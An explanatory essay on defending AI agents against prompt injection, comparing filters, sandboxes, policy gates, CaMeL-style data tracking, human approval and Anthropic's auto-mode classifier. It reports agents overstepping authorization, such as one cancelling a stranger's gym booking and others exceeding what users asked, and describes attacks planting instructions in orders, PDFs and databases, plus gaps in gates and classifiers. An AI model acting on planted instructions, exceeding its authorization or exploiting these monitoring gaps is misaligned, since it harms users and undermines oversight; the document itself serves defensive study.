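A model could instead refuse to send credentials anywhere, whoever asks. That would stop this attack, but it would also stop engineers from using the model to move credentials between systems for legitimate reasons. Anthropic concludes that only limits enforced outside the model would have held, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

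Ignoring planted instructions and questioning the user's own appear to be separate abilities, so progress on the first does not necessarily carry over to the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But in agentic tests without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

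After the exercise, staff shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff then added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

### Could any filter be complete?

If stronger attackers keep getting through, perhaps no filter could stop every attack, however well trained. There are several arguments for this conclusion, and they prove different things. A filter here means anything that inspects text and decides whether an agent may act on it, including the model's own judgement.

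The simplest argument involves no mathematics. Suppose two orders at the online shop carry the same delivery note, which says the customer paid twice and asks for a refund of the second charge. The note is true on one order, and the shop wants its agent to act on it. An attacker wrote the note on the other. A filter that reads only the note receives identical input in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently and will either let the attack through or block the honest refund. More training cannot help, because the difference between the two cases is not in the text. The February exercise was a real example, since the prompt would have read the same if the employee had understood and wanted every step.

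This argument assumes that the filter has access only to the text. If it can also check the payment records for two charges, the attack fails unless the attacker can alter the records too. The argument also assumes that the shop wants its agent to act on some of the notes it reads. A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, and so does an agent that never issues a refund because of a note. The argument rules out only a filter that uses the text alone to stop every attack while letting through everything legitimate.

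A second argument comes from the theory of computation. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any non-trivial question about what a program computes. An agent that inspects a stranger's code therefore cannot always tell whether running it would do harm. But Turing's result concerns a checker that must answer correctly about every program, with no limit on the program's running time or memory. A practical checker can return "not sure" and refuse to run the code. People find antivirus software useful despite the same limit.

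The last argument is that a language model assigns some probability to every possible next token, so training can make a harmful tool call very unlikely but not impossible (unless the software that picks the tokens discards the unlikeliest ones). This is true, but a nonzero chance of failure doesn't by itself make a system insecure. Someone could also guess an encryption key on the first try, but people still consider encryption secure because the chance would be negligible even if every computer in the world were guessing. Nasr and colleagues accept security of that kind, but they don't call a defence secure if a cluster of commodity processors can break it in 24 hours. A failure rate of 0.1% per attempt is far too high to meet the standard of encryption.

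None of these arguments establishes a limit on how far training could reduce the success rate of attacks that are recognizable from their text. But they do show that it is a mistake to wait for a perfect filter, at least for agents that must sometimes act on what strangers write.

### When a low rate is enough

Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that "we have largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice", and cited Gray Swan's results for Opus 5 as support. The software blogger Alderson objects that the results don't show this. From the 2% success rate after 15 attempts, Alderson estimates that an attacker would need roughly 500 attempts to succeed. If attempts are independent, 500 gives about even odds. Manufacturers redesigned their chips to stop attacks on the AES encryption standard that worked by timing a computer's memory, even though those attacks needed hundreds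 of millions of measurements.

Alderson argues that a security fix has to work every time, and that nobody would accept a fix for SQL injection that worked 99.99% of the time because it would be "a vulnerability with extra steps". The comparison is a fair criticism of Cherny's phrase "largely solved", which suggests that users can stop worrying. But part of the reason nobody accepts a 99.99% fix is that a complete one exists and is easy to apply. Where no complete fix exists, as with spam or forged cheques, people consider how much harm a failure would do.

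Anthropic makes this reply in its article on containment, where it divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. If the damage is small, a low failure rate may be enough, so how low the rate has to be depends on what the agent can reach. Suppose attackers plant 10,000 false notes a year in the shop's orders, each instructing the agent to refund $60, and the agent follows 0.1% of them. The shop loses about $600. If the same agent could email out the records of 50,000 customers, about ten attacks a year would succeed at that rate, and the first could expose every customer.

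The $600 estimate, however, assumes that attacks succeed 0.1% of the time. If they succeeded 91% of the time, as Gray Swan's did against Opus 5, the same notes would lead to about $546,000 in refunds without a cap. The shop's limit of $500 a day would cap the loss at $182,500 a year, whatever the model did.

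## What permissions and sandboxes can guarantee

The shop's daily cap holds whatever the model does, even if an attack leads it to request more money, because the code that enforces the cap only compares each refund with a running total that the model cannot change. Defenders of containment base their case on this kind of guarantee. Brooker recommends a "strong, deterministic, exact, layer of control outside the agent", and considers "outside" the most important word. Brooker argues that training and careful prompting help an agent succeed but cannot make it safe, because they have to restrict the flexibility that makes an agent worth using.

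The strongest version of the claim is that if ordinary code can check a rule, and every action has to pass through that code, then nothing the model writes can lead to an action that breaks the rule. The claim doesn't depend on how easily the model can be manipulated, so Gray Swan's 91% success rate against Opus 5 isn't evidence against it.

A test of containment can therefore insert harmful tool calls directly, without persuading the model to make them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) did this, assuming that an attacker already controlled the model, and checked whether its enforcement layer stopped the calls. The calls came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Some of them did no harm even without the layer, for instance because the agent had not yet loaded the data that the attack needed.

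### Four older ideas

The claim is much older than language models. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced the reference monitor. Bhattarai and Vu's *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes it as a checkpoint that every security-relevant operation must pass through and that is independent of the program it constrains. The shop's policy gate meets this description only if the payment service accepts no refund calls that bypass it. Brooker's design for agents in the cloud meets this condition by restricting the network so that the agent's environment can send data only to the gateway where the policy code runs.

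A reference monitor can stop a program from opening a file, but it is harder to stop the program from passing on data it is allowed to read. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run a stranger's program on private data and be sure that it would not leak the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson considered that rule "quite impractical". Some leaks are subtle. For example, the program's owner has to receive a bill, so the program could encode a little of the customer's data in the amount. It could also slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect. Blocking every such channel may take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting how much data can get out, for customers who can accept some leakage. The shop's cap on refunds applies the same reasoning to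 money.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, "every program and every user of the system" should have only the privileges the job requires (quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). An agent that summarises the day's mail does not need permission to send mail, and without that permission it cannot obey a planted instruction to forward a password.

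A program may also have the privileges it needs but use one for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) at the computer-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive their debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to keep them apart. An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's privileges has much the same problem.

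Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a ticket for the billing file, but didn't have one.

### What each limit can prove

The simplest limits are on file access. If the operating system restricts an agent's programs to one folder, they cannot read or change anything elsewhere, but they can still ruin what is in the folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion. The folder may contain a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to a file somewhere else, so Anthropic warns that the software must follow the link before checking whether the file is in the permitted folder. Otherwise, the agent could use the link to reach files outside it.

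A sandbox with no network connection guarantees that the agent's programs cannot send anything over the network, whatever they have read. Most useful agents need some connection, so developers list the addresses that an agent may contact. The sandbox then guarantees only that data goes to those addresses, and an approved service may accept stolen data.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox gives a stronger guarantee, because an agent cannot reveal a password it never had. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the sandbox a pass with reduced powers that lasts for one session. This prevents theft of the password, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use the pass for anything it permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions its holder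 is authorized to take there.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes an agent in Australia, running on Claude, that cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked while booking a gym class for its user. The gym's booking service let any caller cancel any reservation. A sandbox would not have helped, because the agent had legitimate access to the service. CoSAI concludes that a sandbox determines what an agent can reach, and that a separate rule has to determine what it may do there. In this case, the rule had to specify whose reservations the agent could cancel.

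A policy gate can enforce a rule like that, but it checks only what its author thought to include. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate that checked where a tool call would send something by looking for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool has fields for "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", and none of these were on the gate's list. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to refuse access by default and list what is permitted. A gate built on that principle would have refused any call with an unfamiliar field.

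The gate's protection also depends on the tool's code. If a file-writing tool secretly reports to a logging service, as in the example from Adam and colleagues, a gate that permits the write also permits the report. They propose that software analyse each tool's code in advance, list its effects on files and networks, and reject the tool if any effect lacks a sandbox of its own.

Each of these guarantees depends on the code being correct. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that this is hard to establish because security is a negative requirement, meaning that a designer has to show that no forbidden path exists. Ordinary use won't reveal such a path because ordinary users don't look for one. They therefore recommend mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line. They also warn that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can produce "false confidence in the system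 as a whole".

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products differently. Claude.ai runs code in a temporary container, an isolated compartment on the company's servers. Claude Code runs on the user's computer in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Cowork also runs code on the user's computer, but inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

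| Product | What the agent's code can reach | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Files in that session's container | The user's computer |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox | Files on the computer for reading, and the project folder for writing | Other files for writing, and the network unless the user opens it |
| Claude Cowork | The folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's own settings | The user's other files and stored credentials |

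The container on Anthropic's servers puts the least at risk for the user, unless the user connects services such as an email account, which add to what the agent can reach. It is also the least useful of the designs for continuing work, because its files disappear when the session ends.

Claude Code's sandbox relies heavily on the network limit. The agent's programs can read a file of cloud credentials, which is harmless as long as they cannot send it anywhere. If the user opens the network, the credentials are exposed unless the user has also blocked access to that file. Another weakness is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox.

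The first version of Cowork had no component with the authority to make such exceptions, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. But whenever the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the loop that calls the model outside and left only code execution inside, where the same limits on files and networks still apply. The company also moved locally installed tool servers outside, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. It now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, so the virtual machine's guarantee does not cover them.

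Isolation also has drawbacks. A company's security software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to review exported logs afterwards. Adam and colleagues object that a container confines an agent's useful effects along with its harmful ones. They expect users to switch off blanket restrictions, such as a ban on network access, as soon as these get in the way, which would remove any guarantee the restrictions provided.

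Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has held up, but code it wrote around that software has failed. This is the company's own account, though it is more credible because it includes several embarrassing failures. Willison praised Anthropic for publishing it, because sandbox makers rarely provide enough documentation for outsiders to judge how far to trust a sandbox.

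### What the refund rule prevents

Brooker states the refund rule in one sentence: each order can be refunded once, for no more than the purchase price. Under this rule, if the shop has 2,000 orders still eligible for refunds, worth $120,000 in total, an attacker who controls the model can cause at most $120,000 in refunds.

The sample code in Brooker's post enforces a different rule. It permits a refund if the caller is the refund agent and the amount is less than 500. It does not look up the purchase price or check for earlier refunds. Unless the refund service makes those checks itself, an attacker could repeatedly refund $499 on a $60 lamp. The code is only an illustration, but it shows how easily someone could feel protected by a stated rule that their code does not enforce.

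Enforcing the stated rule takes more work. The gate has to get the purchase price from the shop's records, because a price in the model's call could come from the attacker. It also has to record each refund before checking the next call, or two simultaneous calls for the same order might both pass. The rule also denies a second refund to an honest customer who returns two items from one order a week apart.

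Even if the shop enforces the rule perfectly, it can still suffer losses besides those from false claims. The agent may refuse an honest customer. An attacker may cause thousands of refunds that are each within the limit, so the shop also needs its daily cap. The rule also doesn't restrict the agent's other tools, which might include one that sends email.

Brooker adds in a footnote that the tools must not allow anyone to use them as deputies with side effects of their own, which is Hardy's problem again. Brooker is fairly relaxed about this, reasoning that cloud services generally assume their callers may be hostile and restrict what each can do. That is probably true of many services, but the gym's booking service didn't take these precautions.

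### Keeping dangerous powers apart

A limit like the refund rule suits money better than data, because the harm from a leak is hard to quantify. Lampson noted that a leak also usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who receives wrong results has evidence for a complaint.

Willison therefore looks at combinations of powers. The "lethal trifecta" in the title of Willison's 2025 article is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs untrusted content to give the agent instructions, private data to steal, and external communication to get the data out. Sometimes a single tool supplies all three. A tool server for GitHub, a code-sharing site, could read public comments that anyone can write, open private projects and publish changes that others can see. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, because no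 vendor can protect people who combine tools themselves.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these three capabilities: processing untrustworthy input (A), accessing sensitive systems or private data (B), and changing something or communicating externally (C).

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that an attacker wants to use to steal the contents of an inbox. Without A, the bot reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Without B, it handles no real private data, perhaps because it runs in a test environment. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft.

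Each version blocks the theft only under certain conditions. If the bot reads mail only from close friends, an attack can still reach it when a friend forwards a stranger's message or loses control of an account. A bot in a test environment is safe but cannot manage real mail. If the bot can write only to trusted recipients, an attacker can still make it send them false information. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers.

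An agent can also change its combination during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems but permanently loses the ability to communicate. A planted instruction may still be in the model's input, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds.

The refund agent has all three properties, because it reads customers' messages, looks up orders and pays out money. Meta requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation" for such agents, but does not specify what would count. A policy gate is arguably reliable enough for refunds, because the shop can calculate their maximum cost. It would be a much less convincing safeguard for emails that the agent writes with access to customers' records.

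### Tracking where data came from

Both Willison's advice and Meta's rule ignore how an agent uses its powers. An agent might read a stranger's email and send a message to the user's colleague without letting the email influence the message, and they would still count this as the dangerous combination. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to permit such work by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. The name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", after the kind of ticket that Hardy recommended. It works in five steps:

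1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data that the tools will return. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program.
3. When the plan requires someone to read untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as an email address.
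4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Any new value that depends on an old one gets the old one's tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a set of policies. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting and whose last email contains Bob's address. In simplified form, the privileged model's program might be:

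```
message = read_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

Suppose an attacker wrote that last email and included an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never receives this text, and its program has no step that forwards an inbox, so the instruction cannot have that effect. But the attacker may still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Willison's earlier design, which also used a privileged and a quarantined model, had no defence against this. CaMeL tags the address as coming from an email. If the policy allows messages only to known addresses, the interpreter stops and prompts the user.

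CaMeL thus offers one guarantee about the plan and another about the data. The guarantee about the plan, as defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that untrusted data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but cannot add a new one. The guarantee about the data is only as good as the policies, which someone has to write and keep up to date.

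Garby, Gordon and Sands, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), ran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on, but it also completed far fewer tasks. One of the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model's plan was a program that read each instruction and ran the matching tool, which gave control of the agent to whoever had written the file. Garby and colleagues describe such cases as a limit of data tracking in general, because four independently developed systems had trouble with the same few tasks.

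### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an undefended agent on ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found a much larger drop in performance when they tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies, so the drop came from fixed plans alone.

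CaMeL appears to reduce task completion more when its policies are on. *Kairos* (2026) reports tests on AgentDojo in which CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on one agent from 28.3% to 0.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 72.0% to 37.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system. Both comparisons come from developers of rival defences, who had less reason to make CaMeL perform well. Still, together with the results from Garby and colleagues, they make it hard to believe that CaMeL protects agents with almost no loss of usefulness.

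Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before it knows what the tools will return. An ordinary agent can try something else when it gets an unexpected result, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already includes that possibility. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and CaMeL continued with the plan unchanged. Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL, probably because they anticipate more of the possible results when they write the plan.

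This trade is deliberate, since an agent that can respond to anything it reads can also respond to an attacker. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers whose designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

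Their solution is to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new method. The change lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. The interpreter still has one known gap, since it can miss that a value depends on untrusted data when the data only determined which branch the program took.

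### The claim that fixed boundaries are necessary and sufficient

Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, make the most ambitious claims for containment. They write that deterministic enforcement outside the model is necessary for authorization security, and that their Trinity Defense Architecture is sufficient for it. A system has authorization security, as they define it, if it never carries out an action or a transfer of information that its policy forbids.

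Trinity puts a gate in front of the tools, labels information by its sensitivity, and separates the component that reads untrusted material from the one that can act. The gate has a finite list of permitted types of action. The model proposes an action from the list, and a checking function, written σ, takes the action, its parameters and the context and returns a decision:

σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

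Other trusted code turns the model's proposal into a real tool call only if the check σ returns "allow". Bhattarai and Vu's theorem is that if σ is deterministic and correct, uses no language model and checks every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies.

The theorem is true almost by definition. If nothing happens without σ's approval, then an action that σ denies does not happen. The theorem is useful because it shows what the guarantee depends on. It requires no assumptions about the model, but developers do have to get several other components right. Bhattarai and Vu list these as the parser that reads proposals, the policy engine, the code that labels information, the adapters that call the tools, and the log. Developers also have to write a policy that forbids the right things. The email gate that did not check the "cc" field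 could satisfy the theorem and still let an email copy in a stranger, because its rule did not forbid that.

The paper's own example has a similar gap. A PDF contains a hidden instruction for a research assistant to email out a secret key, and the gate blocks the email because the key is confidential and nobody has declassified it. But declassifying is one of the actions the model may propose. The protection therefore depends on who can approve a declassification, which the example policies don't specify.

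"Sufficient" applies only to authorization. Bhattarai and Vu state that Trinity does not prevent harm through permitted actions, such as a harmful email sent by a user who is allowed to send email. A false claim for a $60 refund is the same kind of case. Bhattarai and Vu call their boundaries "one essential layer, not a complete solution".

The necessity claim is sound if security means a guarantee against every possible attack, since training can only make a forbidden action less likely. It is less convincing as a claim about what makes an agent trustworthy, as their title presents it. They write that a 5% attack success rate is not reassuring when a single success can expose credentials. They are right about credentials, but the same rate can be acceptable when a successful attack can only trigger a small refund.

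Bhattarai and Vu have not yet shown that Trinity is practical. They propose targets of blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reducing task success by less than 10%, but they report no measurements. CaMeL, which also puts ordinary code between the model and its tools, missed the task-success target even with the strongest models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. The targets may be easier to meet for a narrow job such as refunds, where a developer can list every action in advance.

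They also write that the list of actions can grow to include any legitimate use but "cannot include unbounded, free-form execution", which rules out an unrestricted command line. A developer could list "run this program in a sandbox" as a single action, but σ would barely constrain what the program does, and the guarantee would be only as strong as the sandbox.

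## What human approval adds

The shop's policy gate cannot tell an honest claim for a broken lamp from a false one, but an employee who asks for a photo sometimes can. The best reason to keep a person involved is that people can judge matters that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. The harness can guarantee that a refund waits until somebody clicks "approve", but it can't guarantee that they judge the claim correctly, and the wait does little good if they don't look at it.

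### Three places for a person

The shop could involve its staff in three ways. The model could have no tools and only recommend refunds, which an employee issues. It could write refund calls that the harness holds until an employee approves each one. Or the calls could run immediately while an employee watches, ready to stop the agent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The shop's options fit this scale loosely:

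| Arrangement | Nearest role | What the person has to do | How harm gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | Operator | Carry out each step | The person follows bad advice |
| Agent that asks before each action | Operator, by design | Judge each call | The person approves without reading |
| Agent that a person can interrupt | Between consultant and observer | Notice trouble in time | The person notices too late |

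The essay counts an agent that asks before every action as low in autonomy, rather than placing it at the approver level, because its design involves the user at every step. But the scale doesn't measure how much attention the user pays. Someone who approves three hundred requests without reading them has less influence than an observer who is paying attention. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among its open questions.

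### Advice that a person carries out

Taking tools away from a model may just move the risk, because people still run commands and send emails that a model wrote. An assistant can also make code less secure without making any tool calls. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

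If a model refuses to execute tool calls, a person has to carry out the steps, and might complete a few dozen in a day where an agent could complete thousands. An attacker who deceives the model also has to get the harmful step past that person. But a command that a user pastes into a terminal usually runs with all the user's permissions, while a harness can run the same command in a sandbox. Refusal is probably safer for people who read what they paste, but it may be worse than a well-contained agent for people who don't.

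Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the classic case for this arrangement in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He defined an agent as a system that works out which action would best serve some goal and then takes it. A "tool AI" does the same calculation but shows a person the result, along with the alternatives and their likely consequences. Google Maps, for example, proposes a route that the driver can ignore. Karnofsky was writing about hypothetical machines of far greater ability, and he thought that people who feared them had neglected this safer design. The main objection is that perhaps nobody could judge a long plan from a system that knows much more than they do, and a person who carries out a plan without understanding it does little more than a harness would.

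The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such systems would tend to become agents whatever their designers preferred. Gwern argued that a person who has to approve each step is slow and expensive, so anyone who removes that person gains an advantage over competitors. Gwern also argued that agents will be more capable, because a system that can choose its own experiments, data and computations learns more than one that waits for people to supply them.

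Programmers' habits fit the economic half of Gwern's argument. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But this trend is not inevitable. Banks accept slow procedures where an error would cost more than the delay, and laws can remove the advantage of going faster. Gwern predicts that voluntary refusal will be hard to sustain, but his argument doesn't show that it would be a mistake.

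Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help researchers or act as a guardrail for an agent, estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm so that other software can block it if the estimate is too high.

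The obvious objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, have software carry out the answer, and repeat. Using the predictor as a guardrail avoids that loop but means accepting tool calls, because a guardrail is only useful if there is an agent to guard. The predictor would then be a more principled version of the classifiers that already approve agents' actions.

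### What a 93% approval rate can show

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but asked before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 it was reporting 97%. It attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful requests, because it also depends on how many requests are harmful. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 are harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects those 70 and approves 93%. A reviewer who rejects 70 at random also approves 93%, but catches only about five of the harmful ones. If only one of the 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a 93% rate would mean that the reviewer had rejected at least 69 harmless requests.

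The same doubt applies to another of Anthropic's comparisons. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may be reading the plans more carefully, or the plans may need changing more often. Even when people do approve out of habit, fatigue is only one possible cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also mentions pressure to deliver.

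A better measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer rejects. Calculating it requires knowing which requests are harmful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. They would also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that fail to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their work to score well. The share of harmless requests rejected also needs to be measured, since a reviewer who rejects every request would have a perfect catch rate.

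Anthropic has since planted errors of this kind. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

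This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93%. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people guarding their own files might take more care. The fall from 17% to 5% could also partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, if people who clicked through quickly got there more often. Anthropic was also about to replace these prompts with its own product. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to fully explain an 86% failure rate on commands that were meant to be obvious.

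People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Yan's counts imply that people with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, while those who decided on each action blocked about 60%. Automated review blocked roughly 54%.

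A reviewer who stops 60% of unwanted actions is far from reliable but still adds considerable protection. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish why their results differ, but it may matter that Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, about everyday actions they could understand.

### Letting a classifier approve

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue, which is to have a second model do the approving. Ordinary code first lets through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned. This prevents the agent's explanations from persuading the classifier to approve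 an action, and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching it directly.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

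Greater convenience meant missing more dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. Auto mode's full process missed 17% of them, hence the company's widely repeated figure that it catches about 83%. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%.

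In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Judging what a request authorizes is hard for people too, but the user at least knows what they meant.

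Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. By August it had concluded that few people review that carefully. In the planted-command test, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed. Adding these testers' review to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only to 943.

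From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode, so users no longer approved each action unless they chose to. A later release made auto mode the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

The company's other evidence for the change is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the figures don't measure how often each mode led to a flag. When the company Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. But the attacks had worked only 0.09% of the time without auto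 mode or any other added safeguard, so the test could show very little about what the classifier adds.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants independent confirmation and points to the 11% of dangerous commands that got through. Willison describes an attack that might succeed, in which a software package's setup instructions include downloading some model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals the user's data.

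A classifier of this kind is outside the agent's model, but it is not a policy gate, because it doesn't follow fixed rules. A new attack could lower its measured catch rate, so it cannot replace a limit that holds whatever the model writes. It is better to compare it with the human approver it replaces, and on the available evidence it performs better than a tired approver.

### The critics' case against oversight

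Critics of agents had reached a similar view of tired reviewers, but the AI Now Institute concludes from it that even more restricted agents, which ask a developer for approval, should be avoided. It argues that developers in a hurry tend to trust the machine and grow tired of prompts, so they can't intervene meaningfully and the agent can still run arbitrary code.

The planted-command results support the premise, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what else limits the agent. AI Now is right that a tired approver leaves the user's machine open to attack if approval is the only safeguard. An attacker can do much less damage after a careless approval if the command runs in a sandbox without network access or credentials.

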